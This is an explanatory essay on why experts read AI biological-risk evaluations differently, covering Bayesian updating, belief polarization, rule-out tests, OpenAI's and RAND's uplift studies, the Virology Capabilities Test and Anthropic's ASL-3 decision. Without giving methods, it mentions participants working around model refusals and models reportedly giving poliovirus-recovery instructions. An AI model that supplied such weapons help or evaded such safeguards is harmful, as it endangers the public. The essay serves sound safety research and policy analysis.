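# Why Experts Draw Opposite Conclusions from the Same AI Capability Results

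## How one test result can support opposite conclusions

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping someone make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or doing AI research without human staff. They publish much of what they learn in papers and in the reports that accompany new models. These capability findings, which describe what a model can do or can help a person do, inform decisions about safeguards, release and regulation. Specialists who accept the same finding often disagree about what follows from it.

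By June 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published in AI Frontiers, treats results like this as a warning that widely available AI makes work with viruses easier for everyone, including would-be attackers. Ho and Berg (2025) considered the same test alongside others in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons.

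### The steps between a score and a harm

Nobody in this dispute contests the scores. But a score indicates danger only if it reflects an ability the model also has outside the test, a particular person can use that ability, and using it leads to harm. A reader can doubt any one of these conditions and accept the others.

The most familiar doubts are about the test itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end. Ho and Berg are more critical of ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors planted in public laboratory protocols. Those errors may not resemble the ones that occur in practice, and a real attacker could open the correct protocol instead.

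Even a real AI ability helps some people more than others. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as hand skills and expert judgement, which is hard to write down, and a novice may lack the skill to act on good advice. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the resources a person already has to the built part of a ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory may need only one or two more rungs before an attack becomes feasible, while a beginner with the same model remains far below that point.

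The last link is physical and requires materials, equipment, a place to work, and a way to avoid notice. Ho and Berg report virologists' view that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire discreetly, but also the reply that quite a lot of people already have access to one.

Doubt about a single link can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one reader gives each of the three links an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it. The whole chain then has about a 51% chance of holding. Another reader agrees about two links but gives the other only a 5% chance, which lowers the total to about 3%. If the two argue only about the overall risk, they may not notice that they agree about two of the three links.

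The argument is easier to manage with a threat model, which is a specific account of who would cause harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an example in which a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 tries to synthesise one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. The example assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for this group, so PhD-level advice on technique that they could follow would be worrying. The same advice might change very little for a team of trained virologists.

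Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. A model can answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have worked as well. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform with and without the model, often in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to the two groups at random.

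### Bayes' rule and two readers

Readers also bring different expectations to a result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, separates what a reader believed beforehand from what the evidence adds. Its odds form is the easiest to work with:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds before the result come from the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

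P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose two readers are assessing the claim that a certain model would give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. They agree that a high test score is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. (The figures in this and the following examples are invented.) Before seeing the score, the sceptical reader gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. A high score multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 99, or about 3%. The worried reader starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and ends at 9 to 7, or about 56%.

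Both updated correctly. They learned the same thing from the score and revised their estimates in the same direction, but one now thinks the claim is more likely true than false, while the other still thinks it is very unlikely. The gap between their estimates grew from 29 to 53 percentage points.

More evidence would eventually persuade the sceptic, provided each result added something new. Four such results of the same strength would raise their estimate from 1% to 45%, and a fifth would raise it to 71%. But if the sceptic's worry is that written questions are a poor guide to laboratory work, five written tests share that weakness, and together they may count for little more than one.

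So far the readers have agreed on the likelihood ratio, but they can also disagree about it. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, and then see it score 44% where experts score 22%. One compares the model with the experts, judges the score three times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, and raises the estimate to 43%. The other believes that a single bad instruction ruins weeks of laboratory work, so a dangerous model would have to get nearly everything right. This person judges a score of 44% perhaps half as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, and lowers the estimate to 11%.

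### Bias, and divergence without it

Psychologists long took movement of this sort as a sign of faulty reasoning. The classic experiment appears in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) report that the experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48, half firmly in favour of capital punishment and half firmly against. Each student read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not, along with criticisms of each study's method. On scales from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points, and opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8. At the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

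Lord and colleagues used the term "biased assimilation" for this habit of accepting agreeable evidence at face value and picking disagreeable evidence apart. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) later used two experiments to explain how it happens. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and searched harder for rebuttals, so they judged those arguments weaker.

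Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argued that the death-penalty result does not prove bias, because two careful reasoners can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they hold different beliefs about how it came about. Their simplest illustration is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two passers-by agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

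They built a similar account of the students. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and also an 80% chance that the experts' consensus is that it doesn't. She also believes that when the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias makes a study equally likely to point either way. Conflicting studies are then more or less what she would expect if she were right and the experts were wrong. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues assign, one study on each side raises her confidence in deterrence from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose assumptions mirror hers, drops from 20% to about 12%, and both updates follow the rules of probability.

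If two people differ only in how likely they thought a claim was beforehand, and they agree about how the evidence bears on it, the evidence cannot make one more confident and the other less confident if both reason correctly. For that to happen, they must also disagree about something that affects how they interpret the evidence. In the virology case, they might disagree about how much success at written troubleshooting carries over to lab work, which an experiment can test.

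Jern and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like Alice and Bob. To control what people assumed, they ran their own experiment with 417 online participants. Each participant saw a chart showing how common four diseases were among patients with certain symptoms, judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition the chart gave good reason to dismiss one result as spurious, so a correct reasoner should have grown more confident in the first diagnosis. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely accurate, 43% did grow more confident, against 22% in a control condition where the results cancelled out. In a condition where the correct response was to lose confidence, 63% did so, against 39% of controls. But when participants were not asked about accuracy, the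 most common response in the condition where confidence should have grown was to become less certain, at 40%. The experiment therefore gives partial support, since background beliefs moved people in the predicted direction but many did not respond as a correct reasoner would.

It is also unclear how often mixed evidence drives people apart. Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and found much the same pattern. But the original study had no control condition, since every student saw both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996) had already found, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, that true polarization occurs but is infrequent. People who disagree over AI tests may therefore be like the 1% and 30% readers,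 who move the same way but stay far apart, more often than they are like Alice and Bob.

One check for telling reasoned divergence from bias is to ask how the opposite result would have changed the person's opinion. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify that. The philosopher Kevin Dorst observes in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion, so nobody can rationally foresee which way they will drift. Dorst rejects those assumptions for ambiguous evidence, where the rational response is not obvious, and argues that even predictable polarization can then be rational. AI test results are often ambiguous in this way, so a predictable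 reaction to them is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it.

### Why failing a test is clearer than passing it

Many tests of dangerous abilities are rule-out tests. Failing one shows that a model lacks the ability, but passing does not show that the model has it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), AI risk researcher Luca Righetti has argued along these lines that a model that cannot answer biology questions is probably safe in that respect, while one that can may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon.

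When a test is much easier than the real task, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 99 times in 100 and a harmless one 60 times in 100. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 99 to 60, or 1.65, so a reader who put the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% would raise it to only 41%. A failure has a ratio of 1 to 40 and would lower that reader's estimate to about 1%. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample statement that treats results this way. A score below 60%, which is what a human novice scores in their example, would be strong evidence against the worrying capability, while a score of 60% or above would be minor evidence for it and a reason for further testing.

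As models improve, they stop failing the test, which was the reassuring result. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. In the example above, once harmless models also pass 99 times in 100, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 30%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy, describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity" for this reason. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes alone are not strong evidence that it is high. Whether a company should act in that zone is a separate question that depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

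A model's failure on a test can also mislead, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers or users put into getting the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish the least a model can do but never the most. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a hacking test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. In the worked example, suppose that careless testing would make a dangerous model fail 20 times in 100 instead of once. A failure would then lower the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 30% to only about 18%.

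*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by recommending that scores be treated as lower bounds, with a safety margin above them. The right margin depends on how hard the testers tried, which outsiders often cannot tell. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, questioned one task in which it estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers still agreed that the model probably could not replace highly specialised weapons expertise, which was the threshold at issue.

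## OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-4 and o1

Much of the current argument about AI and biological weapons took shape in 2024, over models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Everyone attempted five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Specialists marked the answers on 10-point scales without knowing which participants had used the model.

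With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, though OpenAI suspected that people with the model might just have written down more of what they found. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The results do not show that expertise made the model more useful, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get round its refusals.

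Some readers found the study reassuring. A newsletter item headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the additional risk negligible. An online forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though its author later added a note about an objection from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus found the same figures worrying because experts with GPT-4 had done better on all five tasks, and he considered 0.88 points a large gain on a 10-point scale. His main complaint was about the statistics.

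### Significance and sample size

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a study makes ten independent comparisons and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one meets this standard is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce this risk, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, such as five tasks in each of two groups, the threshold would be 0.5%.

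Whether a result counts as significant can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation (spread) of participants' average scores is 1.5 points. With 25 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gain of 0.88 points or more about 2% of the time, which is significant at the 5% threshold but not at 0.5%. The threshold also mattered for the real data. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

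Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction. It protects against researchers who search through many unplanned comparisons and report one that looks significant by chance, whereas OpenAI set out to learn whether a language model makes people more accurate. He has a good case on total accuracy, since a single test would have answered that question. But OpenAI also compared individual tasks and several other measures, and some correction was reasonable for claims about those.

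Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He likened the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five comparisons would tend to favour that group. He also pointed out that on the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against 1 of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference and five experts in all reached that score, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time. Marcus asked for a larger study with one test chosen in advance, which is sensible given how weak this evidence is.

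The small groups also limited what OpenAI could conclude. With the invented spread above and a 0.5% threshold, a study of this size would need a true gain of roughly 1.5 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Failing to find a smaller effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. OpenAI warned that the study could detect only very large effects. It added that missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm, while standard statistical methods are mainly designed to prevent false alarms.

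A significant result would not have settled the argument, because nobody knew how large a score increase would be dangerous. Marcus reasoned that the consequences could be enormous if the model helped even one malicious expert succeed. OpenAI had found more dangerous material online than it expected, but noted that bioterrorism was rare. It inferred that the main obstacles were probably laboratory access and expertise, which a model that supplied only information would not remove.

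### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In the same month, the American research institute RAND published a different kind of experiment, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three played would-be attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models. Four specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 on biological feasibility, and four others scored them on operational feasibility. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which penalises a plan that is weak on either measure. One team earned 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall viability score was 2.37.

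Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No team produced a satisfactory plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the language models of summer 2023.

The exercise had only twelve teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval (a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards.

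Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues ran three additional teams, all with access to a model. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen teams. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the highest-scoring plan. The researchers attributed its score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. The plan also skipped a review stage that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

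People who doubted the danger could now cite two studies without a significant effect, which is why the forum post's title includes "also". Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that both organisations had overstated their results. RAND had tested only planning, but announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model and larger sample might explain why its conclusion was less reassuring than RAND's. Marcus wanted researchers to reconcile the two results before anyone relied on either. Mouton himself cautioned, in remarks reported by DailyAI, that later models might supply the knowledge that the 2023 models lacked.

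Two other RAND authors later reached the opposite conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. In their dialogues, the models gave accurate instructions for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also argued that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, because written instructions can convey more of what a technical project needs than those assessments assume. The 2024 experiments tried to compare how people perform with and without a model's advice, but Brent and McKelvey's evidence covers only the quality of the advice.

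### What o1-preview's scores could rule out

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the accompanying report, OpenAI (2024) rated the model's biological risk Medium, the level for models that can meaningfully help experts recreate a known threat. The next level, High, was for models that can help someone with only basic training, and OpenAI's policy prohibited releasing such a model until safeguards had lowered the risk. The company stated that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

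OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so its only tests of these skills were written ones. Luca Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, examined three of them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had funded two of the three. Righetti treated them as rule-out tests, which could support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and o1-preview clearly failed them.

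| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 73.1–74.5% before completion, 81% for the final model | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7–69.1% | no score published at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning multi-step work with DNA | 36.4–39.4% | 60% |

The ranges cover two versions that OpenAI tested before release. On ProtocolQA, a research version without the final safety training scored 74.5%, and a near-final version of the public model scored 73.1%. The expert figure comes from FutureHouse, which built the test and let its experts use Google. Righetti thought a clear failure on these multiple-choice questions would have been good evidence that the model could not help a novice in the laboratory. But the final model had done about as well as the experts, and OpenAI's report did not mention the experts'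 score.

OpenAI gave no human score for tacit knowledge, so readers could not tell whether 67% or 69% was a failure. o1-preview clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, where it scored roughly halfway between random guessing and the experts. Righetti questioned how much this gap mattered for weapons, since FutureHouse had designed the test around professional research. The experts had also used DNA software that the model lacked, though he acknowledged that a US government pilot study had found that giving models such tools had no clear benefit on this test.

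A novice working with a model may also do better than the model alone. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer biological threat questions with the internet, with GPT-4o or with an unrestricted version of GPT-4o. Righetti read the novices' scores as 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. But a month later, OpenAI reported a score near zero for GPT-4o on its own. He warned that the questions or the marking might have changed between the two reports.

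Righetti said that he could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview deserved a High rating, and that he was unsure whether OpenAI could. He also praised the company for publishing enough detail for others to check its reasoning.

OpenAI soon gathered better evidence for its *o1 System Card* (2024), published that December with the full o1 model. It rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. It also tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 57%, and every model scored below both. This was much closer to the clear failure that Righetti had looked for. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that ProtocolQA's makers have since revised their set of tests, which now also uses free-response tasks, in more realistic settings.

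Other December results were less reassuring. On BioLP-bench, a similar test of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36% against a published expert average of 38.4%. On the tacit-knowledge questions, for which OpenAI now had expert scores, every model beat the median expert's 57%, though none reached the consensus score of 80%. The company kept the Medium rating and repeated its statement about non-experts, while describing its tests as a lower bound on the possible risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the released model and had elicited its abilities badly. To the extent that he was right, the low scores are weaker evidence that the model's abilities were limited.

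### The opposite criticism

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) criticized the same field but thought it had exaggerated the danger. The thirteen authors came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. They identified four published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In the earliest, students without scientific training gathered information from chatbots, but the study had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI included such a group and found no significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully describe its methods. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

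Better studies of this kind would still not have convinced Peppin and colleagues, who thought the threat model was incomplete because it covered access to information but not the physical steps of an attack. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to these later steps, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They were also sceptical about specialised AI tools for designing proteins and genomes, which still needed expert users and scarce data. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing it altogether would be irresponsible.

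They make a strong case that nobody had demonstrated an immediate danger. They also made the stronger claim that current models do not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack, based partly on non-significant results from studies they had just described as immature. Those studies were too small to exclude a moderate effect, so they are poor evidence for either reassurance or alarm.

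Righetti agreed with Peppin and colleagues that the existing tests could not show what a novice would achieve in a laboratory, and both wanted more realistic experiments. In effect, they put the likelihood ratio close to 1. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Righetti thought OpenAI owed the public evidence, because it had released o1-preview without the safeguards required at the High risk level, based on a claim that its tests did not establish. Peppin and colleagues expected evidence from those who wanted to regulate. They advised governments not to rely on or require assessments that lacked rigour, and to focus on models built or trained for biology instead of all general-purpose models.

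OpenAI later adopted a more precautionary position. In June 2025, when newer models were already outscoring virologists on written troubleshooting questions, its executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. The company later classified ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse websites and carry out multi-step research, as High. According to *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, this meant that OpenAI saw a risk of the model giving novices meaningful help.

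## The Virology Capabilities Test and the decision on Claude Opus 4

The laboratory questions OpenAI gave o1 were mostly about general biology. In April 2025, SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test on work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virologists who took it. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The virology score played only a small part in Anthropic's decision.

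### How the test works

SecureBio explained in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that the test was meant to measure the kind of help a researcher would otherwise get from a more experienced colleague. A typical question describes which virus a researcher has been growing, in which cells and for how long, and the test-taker must identify the most likely cause of a problem.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover methods that could be used in vaccine research or to make a weapon.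 SecureBio left out general molecular biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

In the version that SecureBio gave to experts, each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked right only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. This marking keeps scores low and can magnify differences, so a score twice as high need not mean twice as much knowledge. For example, if a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets the whole question right about 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

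The experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their declared specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81% of the virologists on this comparison, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, fourteen months before the results came out.

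The right answer to each question is whatever a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio was surprised by how often individual experts missed that consensus, and suggested that the models did well because they had absorbed the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents. The experts' low average therefore partly reflects strict marking and disagreement within the field, and doesn't mean that they fail at four laboratory problems out of five. Still, a reliable guide to what most specialists would advise is valuable to someone stuck on an experiment.

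### What readers concluded

Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a TIME article, that the results made Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who worked on the test, a "little nervous". Donoughe explained that several past attempts to make biological weapons had failed largely because the people involved lacked the right expertise, and that almost anyone could now consult a virology expert that would not judge them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that earlier models had theoretical knowledge but that models were now gaining "a concerning amount of practical knowledge". He said that companies still without good safeguards in six months would be reckless, and proposed giving unfiltered models only to users with a legitimate need.

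The commentary in AI Frontiers contrasted the few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who use language models, and concluded that public access raises the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That conclusion depends on what fraction of users could turn the advice into a working virus. If there are 300 million users and the model brings one in 100,000 of them up to the necessary level, that adds 3,000 people, many times the commentary's few hundred. If it does so for one in ten million, it adds 30. The conclusion also depends on how many people are already capable. Peppin and colleagues had cited estimates of about 30,000 people with the skills and access, and 3,000 more would increase that by only a tenth. The virology test doesn't measure what fraction of users a model would bring up to the necessary level, because no novice used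 a model to take it.

SecureBio made the narrower claim that models can give troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training to acquire. It said the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. It also considered the objection that a beginner would not know enough to ask such detailed questions, and replied that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the test starts. This argument about how novices learn is plausible, but SecureBio had not observed it happening. Even the experts had little experience of using models this way. Almost all of those SecureBio asked expected large productivity gains from a model this good, but none of them was using one at work.

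Sceptics can accept all these scores, since a model can name the most likely cause of a failed culture without having grown the virus or checked that it works. Besides hand skills and access to equipment, they point to the repeated physical testing that any weapon would need. Ho and Berg quote a 2025 argument by Norwood that AI could well help at the design stage, but that the need for real-world testing remains "a significant pinch point".

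Ho and Berg thought the sceptics had a point about hand skills but overstated it. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat manual technique as one obstacle among several. Tacit knowledge also includes judgement, so a high virology score should worry anyone who had counted on tacit knowledge in general to stop novices. Finding out how much a lack of hand skills holds novices back requires laboratory testing, which researchers did in 2025.

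Ho and Berg took a position between the two camps. They reviewed eight AI developers' biological testing and considered the virology test much more informative than the two other commonly used public tests. One of those, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resembled a science quiz. They wrote that beating experts on the virology test made it more credible that models could help an amateur, but they remained sceptical about inferring uplift from questions and answers. They thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified even though they found the evidence of danger weak.

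These two judgements are compatible, because justifying a precaution can take much weaker evidence than establishing a danger. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as adding them. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% can consistently say that the model is probably harmless and that the company should add safeguards anyway. Experts in a separate forecasting study had stated in advance how much a score like o3's would raise their estimate of the risk.

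### How developers responded

SecureBio and its partners had sent their results to the major developers months before publication. Chow described four different responses:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged the paper in a draft risk framework in February 2025. It said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as training its Grok models to decline harmful virology requests and filtering their inputs and outputs.
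- OpenAI said it had released o3 and o4-mini with new protections against biological misuse. After a thousand hours of adversarial testing, it reported that the protections had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology.
- Anthropic had published its models' scores on the test in recent system cards, the reports that accompany its models, but had not proposed any specific safeguards in response.
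- Google declined to comment.

Only OpenAI described protections already in place. Its 98.7% figure measures how well those protections worked against its own testers, so it does not show whether the underlying model was dangerous. Google's silence is also hard to interpret, because Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind had used the virology test under an earlier name. They found no published biological test results from xAI.

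Developers also gathered their own evidence in different ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, reported a trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that the most conscientious companies were spending time and money on this work while others did not have to. He wanted lawmakers to require an evaluation before each release.

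### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards for models above a stated level of risk. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate models called classifiers monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biological material, and more than a hundred security measures make the model harder for criminals and other non-state groups to steal.

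Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard for a model that reaches the threshold and also for one that the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it, so being unable to rule out the ability is enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic had no evidence that novices could get substantially further towards a real weapon with the model, which would have shown the ability, but the model had also not clearly failed a test that would have ruled it out. The company said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

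Anthropic made part of the decision before the tests. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger protection, even if it had not yet determined that the protection was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and expected to improve them through use. The ASL-3 label is not strong evidence of what the tests found, because Anthropic planned to use it across a wide range of possible results.

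The results gave Anthropic reasons for caution. Some of its outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. The most direct evidence came from a planning trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

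| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an improvement of 2.8 times or less in this trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's improvement of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out the dangerous ability.

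Opus 4's closeness to the threshold supports this caution. Its group scored 63%, so the multiple would have reached 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic does not state what the ± figures represent, but if they show the spread among participants, an average over eight to ten people is uncertain by more than four points. A slightly different set of volunteers could have put Opus 4 above the threshold. Sonnet 4's multiple of 1.70 was much further below it, and Anthropic released that model under its ordinary safeguards.

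Other results were mixed. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the ability and scores above 80% as indicating it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, counting its best results over five attempts. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while Anthropic had set 27 as its level of concern, and two earlier models had each done slightly better. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

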